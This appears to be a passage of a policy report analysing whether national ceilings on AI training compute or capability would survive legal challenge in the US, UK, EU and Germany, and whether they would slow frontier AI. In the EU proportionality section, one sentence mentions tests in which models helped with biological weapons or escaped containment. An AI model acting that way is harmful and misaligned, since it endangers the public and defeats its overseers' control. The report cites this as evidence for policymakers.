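In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's law requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers had challenged the law as too vague. The Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, since companies can take advice or ask the regulator, and in laws with civil penalties. It tolerates less when a law threatens free speech or other constitutional rights. AI companies have plenty of lawyers, but the penalties for breaking a ceiling would include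 prison, and the companies would have at least an arguable speech claim.

The Court added in *Hoffman Estates* that a requirement of knowledge or intent can make a vague law fairer. This works only when there is a definite fact to know, such as a model's score of 70% on a test named in the statute. A developer can't know that its model "matches human cognition" if nobody has settled what that means. The bill also penalizes reckless developers, whom such a requirement would protect even less.

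A FLOP limit solves most of the vagueness problem if the statute says which operations count and how much error it allows. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause as well as violations, which would make the ban less clear. If a company trained a small model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on data generated by a larger, older model, it would stay under the limit of 10^25, but a prosecutor could call the method a circumvention. The drafters could fix this by listing the methods they mean to forbid.

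A compute ceiling would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge, while a 20-year prison sentence based on the word "match" probably would not. The current definition falls between the two. It would be safer from challenge if the new department had to publish official tests before anyone could go to prison, although Congress would be relying on an agency to define the crime.

### Letting an agency lower the limit

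Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but Congress may let an agency make binding rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has rarely enforced this limit, and its two best-known rulings striking down statutory provisions on this ground both date from 1935.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the most useful precedent for a ceiling. Congress had let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". A couple convicted of making the drug Euphoria argued that only Congress could create a crime. The Court unanimously disagreed. The statute required the attorney general to consider the history and extent of the drug's abuse and the risk to public health, publish 30 days' notice, and let the ban expire after a year, or 18 months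 with an extension. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance for criminal rules than for others, because this statute gave enough either way.

Drug makers used to escape the law by changing a molecule slightly, much as AI developers could escape a fixed ceiling by finding better algorithms. A clause modelled on *Touby* might require the agency to lower the ceiling whenever tests showed that a smaller training run could match the best model that existed when the law took effect. The agency would have to publish its evidence, give notice and defend the new figure in court.

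That design would also suit the justices who want stricter limits on delegation. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Congress had left the attorney general to decide how a registration law would apply to about half a million people convicted of sex offences before it passed. The government won 5–3, but Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, said he was willing to reconsider the usual test. The three dissenters would have let Congress leave only details and factual findings to the executive branch. An agency estimating how much compute it takes to match a named model would be answering a factual question, though a difficult one, rather than deciding the policy question of whether society can tolerate a model that strong.

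The Court declined to tighten the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a charge on telephone companies that pays for services in poor and rural areas. The challengers said Congress had to set a maximum rate or amount. Six justices disagreed, because the statute required the agency to raise what was "sufficient" for the purpose, which meant neither less nor more than the purpose needed. An AI statute that named a purpose and a starting figure would give more guidance than that one did.

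The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, contains a power much like the one in *Touby*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the bill-tracking website BillTrack50, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

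Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a narrower power that would let the government block a model's release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. Such judicial review makes a delegation easier to defend.

### Major questions

A related rule, the major questions doctrine, limits how agencies read the powers they already have. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

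This is a serious obstacle to creating a ceiling without a new statute, which Aguirre suggests an existing agency might begin to do. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large training runs. Forbidding those runs under the same law would require a much bolder reading of it.

The doctrine is less of a problem if Congress expressly allows an agency to lower a ceiling, but the verb would matter. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement covers only moderate changes. A judge might well doubt that "adjust" or "modify" covers a cut from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP, which rapid algorithmic progress could require within three years. A careful drafter would write that the agency may lower the figure by any amount the evidence requires.

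### Why one chamber cannot change the number

Members of Congress who give an agency this power will want a way to overrule it, but letting the House or the Senate veto a change is unconstitutional.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, but the House voted to reverse their decision under a law that let either chamber do so. The Supreme Court struck down that power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) because a vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, which both chambers must pass and the president must have the chance to sign or veto.

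If an agency lowered the ceiling from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the House voted to restore the old figure, the vote would have no legal effect. A developer who relied on it to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be breaking the law. To restore the old figure, Congress would need a vote by both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Since the agency would normally answer to the president, the president would often support the cut and veto any attempt to reverse it.

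Congress has some lawful alternatives to a legislative veto. It can write a schedule of cuts into the statute or make the agency's power expire after a few years. It can also require a waiting period that leaves time to pass a new law, as it did with the computer export limits of the 1990s. S.2938, the Senate testing bill, requires Congress to enact each new definition, which is also valid under *Chadha* but slow.

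### Could a state set its own ceiling?

Congress can regulate AI training under its power over commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power covers even marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affects the national market. Training a frontier model involves chips from abroad, investors and customers across the country, and usually a great deal of money. The long title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A university that trained a model without selling it could object, but it would have to show how its case differs from that of the patients in *Raich*.

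States don't need a grant of power from the Constitution to pass a ceiling. But courts have long read the commerce clause to bar states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or excessively burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court gave states broad freedom to pass laws that affect business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban pressed farmers in places such as Iowa to rebuild their barns. The Court upheld the ban because it treated Californian and outside producers alike, and rejected a broad rule against such laws. Six justices, across different opinions, would still let courts strike down a neutral law whose burden on interstate trade clearly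 outweighs its local benefits.

A California ban on large training runs within the state would probably be constitutional. California might also be able to ban the sale of a model whose developer had exceeded the limit anywhere, since the Supreme Court upheld a similar California law on pork sales. Punishing a San Francisco company for a run in Texas would be harder to defend, because California would be directly regulating conduct in Texas. Opponents would argue that all three laws burden a national industry while giving Californians little protection, since another company could train the same model elsewhere.

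The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI, but so far no federal statute generally bars them from doing so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. The task force can argue that a state law violates the commerce clause or conflicts with federal law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. *Ross* makes the first argument difficult. The second requires a conflicting federal law, and a president's order is not enough on its own. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the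 Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas criminal procedure.

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado on 24 April 2026, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026). The department argued, among other things, that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination allowed unequal treatment by exempting systems used to increase diversity. That argument would not help against a limit on compute. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July, when the administration was still citing it in a new proposal against state AI rules. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) found that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

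Congress could end the argument by passing a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include training, so it would override a state ceiling of either kind. It sets no federal ceiling, although developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations could face disclosure and audit duties. The override would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

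The draft exempts laws of general application, so a state could still ration electricity for all large users. It also exempts laws on distributing and using AI after deployment, so a state might try to ban the sale of models trained above a limit. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar approach. Federal law barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules, and California could not avoid that restriction by banning the sale of meat from pigs that were unable to walk. But the June draft expressly protects state rules on distribution, so a court could reach a different result.

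Congress may not order states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state law must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to operate under federal rules alone. The June draft would probably meet this requirement because it includes federal rules for developers.

The draft has not become law. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors developed from the same framework, has a narrower override. BillTrack50 describes the override as covering new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which don't obviously include a ceiling. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws but had published no text by mid-September. Until Congress passes one of these proposals, it remains legally possible for a state to cap training within its borders.

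### Ranking the obstacles

The table ranks the objections to a federal statute from most to least serious. The ranking assumes that an agency can lower the compute ceiling and that the capability ban carries a long prison sentence.

| Rank | Fixed FLOP ceiling | Capability ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delegation: a court could strike down the power to lower the figure | Vagueness: a court could void the offence or narrow it sharply |
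| 2 | Property: compensation if the law also covers existing lawful models | Property: compensation for lawful models that owners must destroy |
| 3 | Vagueness: mainly disputes over what to count | Delegation: an agency would have to define much of the offence |
| 4 | Commerce power: very unlikely to succeed | Commerce power: very unlikely to succeed |

If a court struck down only the power to lower a compute ceiling, the original ceiling could stay in force, provided Congress had made the two parts separable. That ceiling would constrain capability less as algorithms improved. But if a court struck down the definition in a capability ban, there would be no offence left to prosecute.

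If the June draft became law, federal override would rank first for a state ceiling of either kind. Congress could remove the state's power to limit training by passing a single bill that the president signed, however carefully the state legislature had written its statute.

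## Constitutional limits in Britain and the European Union

Unlike an American court, a British court could not void a ceiling on AI training set by an Act of Parliament, because Britain has no constitutional text that ranks above ordinary law. *Parliament's authority*, published by the UK Parliament, describes Parliament as the supreme legal authority, whose legislation the courts generally cannot overrule. Judges also won't examine how an Act came about, so a developer could not overturn a ceiling by proving that MPs had misunderstood scaling laws. McGarry, a legal academic, quotes the old rule that judges may check only whether the official record shows that both Houses passed the bill and that it received royal assent.

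Some judges have suggested that parliamentary sovereignty has limits. In *Jackson* (2005), a case about the ban on hunting with dogs, Lord Hope said it was "no longer, if it ever was, absolute" (discussed in *Could the Supreme Court reject the Rwanda Bill as unconstitutional*, 2023, on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone). The judges had in mind an extreme case, such as an Act abolishing judicial review. The same blog's *1,000 words / Parliamentary sovereignty* (2014) notes that no British judgment had rejected sovereignty and that only "a very brave judge" would do so. ControlAI's draft superintelligence bill leaves judicial review in place, so these remarks would hardly help a developer challenge it.

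### Declarations of incompatibility

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets British judges apply most of the European Convention on Human Rights. They must read legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible. Where they can't, the higher courts may declare a provision incompatible, but the provision stays in force and the declaration doesn't bind the parties to the case. A developer serving a life sentence for an incompatible offence could therefore remain in prison even after winning a declaration.

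Neither ministers nor Parliament has a legal duty to act on a declaration of incompatibility, but governments usually respond. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025. Higher courts overturned 13 of them, and Parliament had already amended the law in five other cases. The authorities dealt with 28 more, mostly through new legislation. The other 17 were unresolved, the oldest since May 2021.

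A developer who lost in the British courts could go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments Britain is bound by treaty to carry out. Compliance can take a long time. In 2005 the court ruled against Britain's ban on prisoners voting, and more than a decade later ministers settled the matter by letting a few prisoners on temporary release vote.

### Ministers' regulations

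Judges have much more power over rules that ministers make under an Act than over the Act itself. Liberty's *How the Human Rights Act works* explains that courts can strike such rules down if ministers could have written them to comply with human rights. This matters for ControlAI's draft, which leaves most of the working detail to the Home Secretary.

ControlAI's draft requires the burden that precautions place on each developer to be proportionate to the risk that the developer's work will improve a precursor skill, such as hacking. If the Home Secretary used the power to prescribe precautions to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a developer could ask the High Court to quash the limit without raising human rights. A company training a large weather model, for example, could argue that its risk was close to zero. The proportionality duty covers only these precautions, not the draft's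 bans on superintelligence and on automating AI research.

*Bank Mellat* (2013) shows how British judges test proportionality when a minister invokes national security. They ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. The Treasury had cut an Iranian bank off from the British financial system to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order, partly because the Treasury couldn't explain why it had singled out one bank when others posed the same risk. An emergency order against one AI laboratory might face the same objection, which a general FLOP limit would avoid.

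Parliament can always pass a law to restore government measures that judges quash. In January 2010 the Supreme Court quashed orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, because the Treasury had used general words in an old Act to override basic rights. Parliament passed a law reviving the orders about two weeks later. A government worried about litigation would therefore want to set the ceiling's number in an Act rather than in an order, but then only Parliament could lower it as algorithms improved.

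### Parliament's objections to broad powers

Most of the regulations in ControlAI's draft are of a kind that the Commons can vote down but hardly ever has, and the example usually given of it doing so dates from 1979. MPs also cannot amend regulations, so they would have to accept or reject a compute limit as it stood.

A House of Lords committee checks bills for excessive powers of this kind. It reported on an earlier AI bill in December 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Under the committee's guidance, a bill that creates a crime should state the maximum penalty, or at least require ministers to get Parliament's approval for it. ControlAI's draft would instead let the Home Secretary set the maximum fine for the crime of ignoring the prescribed precautions, through regulations that need no vote. The committee can only recommend changes, but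 governments often accept them to get a bill through the Lords.

### Certainty in criminal law

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishing someone for an act that was not a crime when they did it, and requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee which acts are crimes. The Strasbourg court applies the clarity requirement fairly leniently. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court rejected his complaint because a professional can be expected to take legal advice.

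AI companies can afford lawyers too, but Cantoni's lawyers could have read earlier French judgments on the same definition, while the first developer prosecuted for building a superintelligence would have no earlier judgments to consult. The draft's weakest wording is "material improvement", which has no baseline. The Home Secretary could publish test thresholds, but the draft makes them "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of an improvement, so a company that stayed below every threshold could still face trial. Making the thresholds conclusive would remove most of the Article 7 problem, and stating the ceiling in FLOP would also make the problem much smaller.

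The draft also contains a cross-referencing error that matters under Article 7, which covers penalties as well as offences. The clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) deals with the Home Secretary's reviews. British judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but are more cautious about doing so in criminal law.

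Judges could fix some of the other wording by interpretation. The draft's presumption of substantial risk, which a developer might not be able to rebut, could conflict with the presumption of innocence under Article 6. A similar problem arose under the Terrorism Act, which made a defendant charged with belonging to a banned organisation prove a defence. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read the Act as requiring the defendant only to produce some evidence. Courts today could read the AI presumption the same way.

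### Expression and property

Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but a state may restrict it by law when necessary for purposes such as national security and public safety. Developers would cite *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), in which a company wanted to use a satellite dish to show Soviet television at a trade fair. The Strasbourg court held that Article 10 protects the means of receiving information as well as its content. An AI model is arguably such a means, though the court is not known to have ruled on whether training one is expression.

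Even if it is, a ceiling could survive. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld Britain's complete ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. It gave weight to how thoroughly Parliament had examined the ban and its alternatives. Ministers had told Parliament, as the Human Rights Act allows, that they couldn't guarantee the ban was compatible with the Convention. A ceiling passed after long hearings would have a similar record to support it, though Sobel's ten-minute speech would add little to that record.

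The definition of manipulation in ControlAI's draft has its own exception for expression. It excludes persuading people to do things that Article 10 protects. The definition would therefore cover a model that talked people into sabotaging a power station but not one that talked them into joining a peaceful march. Because the exception protects only what the persuaded people do, it does not protect a researcher who publishes a method for automating AI research and might be charged with facilitating superintelligence. A court would have to read that offence narrowly to protect scientific publication.

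The Convention's first protocol protects property. A state normally violates it by taking property without paying anything near its value, but has more freedom when it only controls how owners use their property. After the Dunblane school shooting in 1996, Britain banned most handguns and compensated people who surrendered them. It didn't compensate dealers for lost future trade, and the Strasbourg court rejected a dealer's claim in 2000. AI developers would probably also fail if they claimed lost profits from models they were no longer allowed to train.

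Destroying a model after a conviction is also defensible. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the court accepted the destruction of a book that British magistrates had found obscene. An emergency direction is harder to defend when it makes a company that has broken no rule stop using a model, because the draft has no compensation clause. The draft requires ministers to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, but if the direction were renewed several times, a court might still find that one company was bearing too much of the burden of protecting everybody.

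### What an EU ceiling would need

The European Union can act only where its treaties give it power, and no treaty article mentions dangerous technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to help the single market work. The EU's Court of Justice enforced that condition in 2000, when it annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising because banning advertisements on posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between member countries.

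An outright ban can still qualify as a single-market measure. The court upheld an EU ban on tobacco for sucking in 2004 because several member states had started to ban it separately, which was dividing the market. No member state is known to have proposed a ceiling on training compute, so a new EU law could not yet rely on that argument. Amending the AI Act would be easier, because the court ruled in 2019 that legislators may adapt an existing single-market law to new dangers. In that case, the EU had tightened its firearms law after the terrorist attacks of 2015 by banning some semi-automatic weapons, and the Czech Republic had objected that the change was really about crime.

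The EU could not leave the level of a compute ceiling entirely to the European Commission. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, and the Court of Justice has held that these include political choices that seriously affect fundamental rights. The Commission may adjust the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations because crossing it only brings extra duties. If the Commission cut a ceiling tenfold, that would look much more like a political choice, unless the law gave a formula for the change.

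A ceiling would also have to be proportionate, which means suitable for its purpose and no stricter than necessary. EU judges give legislators considerable discretion when the science is uncertain. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved that it made human infections harder to treat. But they required a scientific risk assessment and said conjecture was not enough. Lawmakers could cite tests in which models helped with biological weapons or escaped containment. They would find it harder to show in an assessment why the danger begins at the chosen limit rather than at one ten times higher.

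Developers could also invoke three rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law can limit all three if it is proportionate and leaves the core of each right intact.

- **Scientific research.** Article 13 says research "shall be free of constraint". There is little case law on it, so a laboratory barred from large experiments would be testing new ground.
- **Conducting a business.** Article 16 is weaker. In 2013 the court let the EU make a broadcaster share short clips of its exclusive football matches almost for free.
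- **Property.** Article 17 requires fair compensation when the state takes property. But in 2003, before the Charter became binding, the court allowed Scottish authorities to destroy diseased farmed fish without paying. The fish had little market value left, whereas a working AI model might be worth billions.

### One member state acting alone

The AI Act would be the first legal obstacle for a member state that wanted its own ceiling. According to its opening recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. A recital isn't binding by itself, but this one is good evidence that the legislators meant the Act to decide which restrictions are allowed across the EU.

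The state's best reply is that the Act excludes most research and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models built solely for science. A member state may be free to regulate what the EU has not. This argument works best for models that nobody intends to sell. For a commercial model, a national training ban would look like an extra condition for entering a market that the EU has already harmonised.

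A state could also argue that superintelligence threatens its national security, which the EU treaties leave to national governments. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that invoking national security does not by itself release a state from EU law, so the government would need evidence of a real threat. Article 114 allows an exception based on new scientific evidence, but only to protect the environment or the workplace, and only for problems specific to that country. Upper Austria tried to use this exception to ban genetically modified crops and lost in 2007.

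In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops at home, and many did. A similar clause in the AI Act would let them set national ceilings on AI training compute and capability.

### Research freedom in Germany

If the EU adopted that clause, Germany would be the hardest place to use it. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of research without authorizing the legislature to limit it by statute. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts limits only where they protect another constitutional value, such as human life. The article covers any serious, methodical search for truth, which can include research in companies. Training a routine commercial model would more likely fall under the freedom to pursue an occupation, which the legislature can limit more easily.

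The choice of number would largely determine how much science was affected. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer at Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take

10^24 ÷ (24,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours

to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling. Reaching Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 would take more than three years.

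The best precedent for a ceiling is a judgment of November 2010 on genetic engineering. The state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged federal rules that put the locations of modified crops on a public register and made growers liable for contaminating their neighbours' fields. The court agreed that the rules restricted research, but upheld them to protect life, health, property and the environment. It reasoned that genetic engineering interferes with the basic structures of life, that its effects may be irreversible, and that legislators may act before science has settled how large the risk is. A German government could make the same arguments about superintelligence. Unlike a ceiling, however, the genetic engineering rules let researchers continue their experiments under conditions.

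In Germany, it has been a crime since 1991 to create embryos for research or destroy them to obtain stem cells, punishable by up to three years in prison, whereas Britain allows research on embryos up to 14 days old. A 2002 German law also bans importing embryonic stem cells, except for important research using cells that existed abroad by a fixed date. The Bundestag, the German parliament, moved that date from the start of 2002 to May 2007 after scientists complained that the older cells were deteriorating. This import rule resembles an AI ceiling that exempts existing models.

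The justification for the embryo laws is harder to apply to limits on AI training. Defenders of those laws rely on the embryo's right to life and on human dignity. The Basic Law calls dignity inviolable, and courts do not weigh it against research. The harm also happens in every experiment, because obtaining the cells destroys the embryo. An AI training run might harm nobody, so the court would have to weigh the probability of harm.

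In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a citizen's request that it make the government act against the particle collider at CERN, which she feared would create black holes that would destroy the Earth. The court held that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving a coherent scientific account of how it could happen. Legislators have more freedom to act on a risk than a citizen has to compel the government to act, and the case for danger from AI has far more scientific support. Still, a German ceiling would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if its sponsors explained how a training run above the limit could cause a catastrophe, and let scientists apply for exceptions.

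Germany might have to compensate companies if it capped AI training compute or capability. A 2011 law set fixed closing dates for the country's nuclear power stations. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016, but ruled that the owners deserved compensation for some investments they had made in reliance on an earlier extension of the stations' operating lives. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. An AI company that had built a data centre in reliance on official promises would have a similar argument.

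## Whether a national ceiling would slow frontier AI

A ceiling could survive every legal challenge and still fail to slow frontier AI. Its supporters reason that frontier models improve because developers train them with more and more compute, and that a few countries hold most of that compute, so a limit in those countries would slow progress everywhere.

### Where the compute is

The geographic part of this argument is strong for the United States but weak for other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all American. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that all of Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute by 2031. A British ceiling would therefore leave nearly all frontier training unaffected, although it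 could affect researchers in Britain, such as those at Google DeepMind in London.

The claim that progress depends on growing training compute is less well supported. The compute used in the largest publicly known training run has only about doubled since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than Grok 4 did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better-chosen training data. But matching Grok 4 on a few benchmarks doesn't establish equal general ability, and the leading companies still want more chips. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according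 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### A simple model of a capped frontier

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12- to 15-fold a year. If a worldwide ceiling capped training runs at the size of the largest one so far, training compute would stop growing and effective compute would grow only threefold a year.

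Capability tends to rise by similar steps for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the fair comparison uses logarithms:

share of the old pace that remains = log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41

With fourfold compute growth, progress would continue at 0.44 times its former pace, so developers would need about four and a half years to achieve what would otherwise have taken two.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The tenfold rate is Epoch AI's best guess for yearly efficiency gains. The 2.5-fold rate is the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and the compute used in training runs can't grow faster than that forever.

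| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Pace that remains under the ceiling | Time to make two years' normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 44% | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 3 | 41% | 4.9 years |
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 3.4 years |
| 2.5 | 3 | 55% | 3.7 years |
| 2.5 | 10 | 72% | 2.8 years |

A ceiling makes less difference if algorithms are improving quickly or if compute growth would slow anyway, as it may well do. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI calculates that they could run out of room to do so within a few years. After that, fourfold annual growth in compute would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

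### What the model leaves out

The model treats efficiency as if it improved by itself, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a growth model around this. In simplified form,

growth in capability = k × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

where k measures how much effective compute helps and r how strongly experiments speed up algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does capability. They measured capability by the length of software task that an AI agent can complete. OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply slower compute growth from about 2028, and on those forecasts an agent that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

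A ceiling on individual training runs removes only the first term in the brackets. Companies could still buy chips and use them for experiments, so efficiency could keep improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, progress would continue at 44% of its former pace, close to the simple model's result. To slow both terms, a legislature would have to limit a company's total research compute. Algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

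Their model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. It therefore excludes the case in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without more chips. The evidence linking compute to task length also comes from only two families of AI models.

The simple model omits some factors that would have the opposite effect. If the best new methods work mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past methods, a ceiling would slow efficiency gains too. The model also assumes that every country obeys the ceiling.

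### Ceilings above and below present runs

A ceiling far above the largest existing run has almost no effect until developers reach it. The largest runs now use close to 10^27 FLOP. If they grow fivefold a year, they will reach a ceiling of 10^28 in about 17 months. If they grow only 2.5-fold a year, they will take two and a half years. Algorithms would have more time to improve under the slower growth, so a run at the ceiling would have about 160 times the effective compute of today's largest run, compared with 48 times under fivefold growth.

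A ceiling could have one early effect, on data centre construction. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that believed the ceiling would last might cancel a site it needed only for training runs above the ceiling.

A ceiling below the frontier sets developers back at once. The Sanders and Casar pause, at 10^25 FLOP, would limit new models to about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Developers would need about four years to make up the difference if training efficiency tripled each year, or about two if it rose tenfold each year. Anthropic would be set back less, since most of its recent models used under 10^26 FLOP. Any company could catch up sooner by training new models on the outputs of its old ones, if the law let it keep the old models.

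### Moving training abroad

A developer could respond to an American ceiling by training somewhere else. Whether it could find enough chips depends on the size of the run. Over 100 days, at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic,

10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100 chips

10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world has about 3 million. A training run of 10^27 operations would take nearly a tenth of those chips, which are scattered among many owners who already have uses for them. A run of 10^25 would fit in one medium-sized data centre. A lower ceiling is therefore easier to escape by moving training to another country.

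Congress can make the ban harder to escape by applying it to American companies wherever they train. To avoid it, a company would then have to move its headquarters and many of its staff, and it might still lose its American customers if the law also barred sales of the model. American firms own most of the world's AI chips, so Congress could also forbid them to rent out capacity for runs above the ceiling. Britain has much less leverage of this kind, and ControlAI's draft doesn't apply to work done entirely abroad.

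*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could enforce worldwide. A global limit would remove developers' incentive to relocate, but no national legislature can enact one.

### Rivals catching up

The most common objection is that a country with a ceiling would lose its lead to one without. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument in response to the Sanders and Casar announcement. He said China will not stop just because the United States does, so the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the risks (ITIF, 2026). Some Democrats agree, including Rep. Liccardo, whose office warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slower innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

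The American lead is short if one compares only released models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In the simple model, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of

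15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

in effective compute. Suppose an American ceiling fixes training runs at their current size, while a Chinese developer benefits from the same better algorithms and keeps increasing its training compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year it would draw level in about a year, and at fivefold growth in under seven months. A ceiling below the Chinese developer's existing runs would put new American models behind much sooner.

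Hardware gives the United States a longer lead over China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total was therefore about 2 million, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that even if Huawei received smuggled advanced memory equal to ten times its expected domestic supply, its 2028 output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

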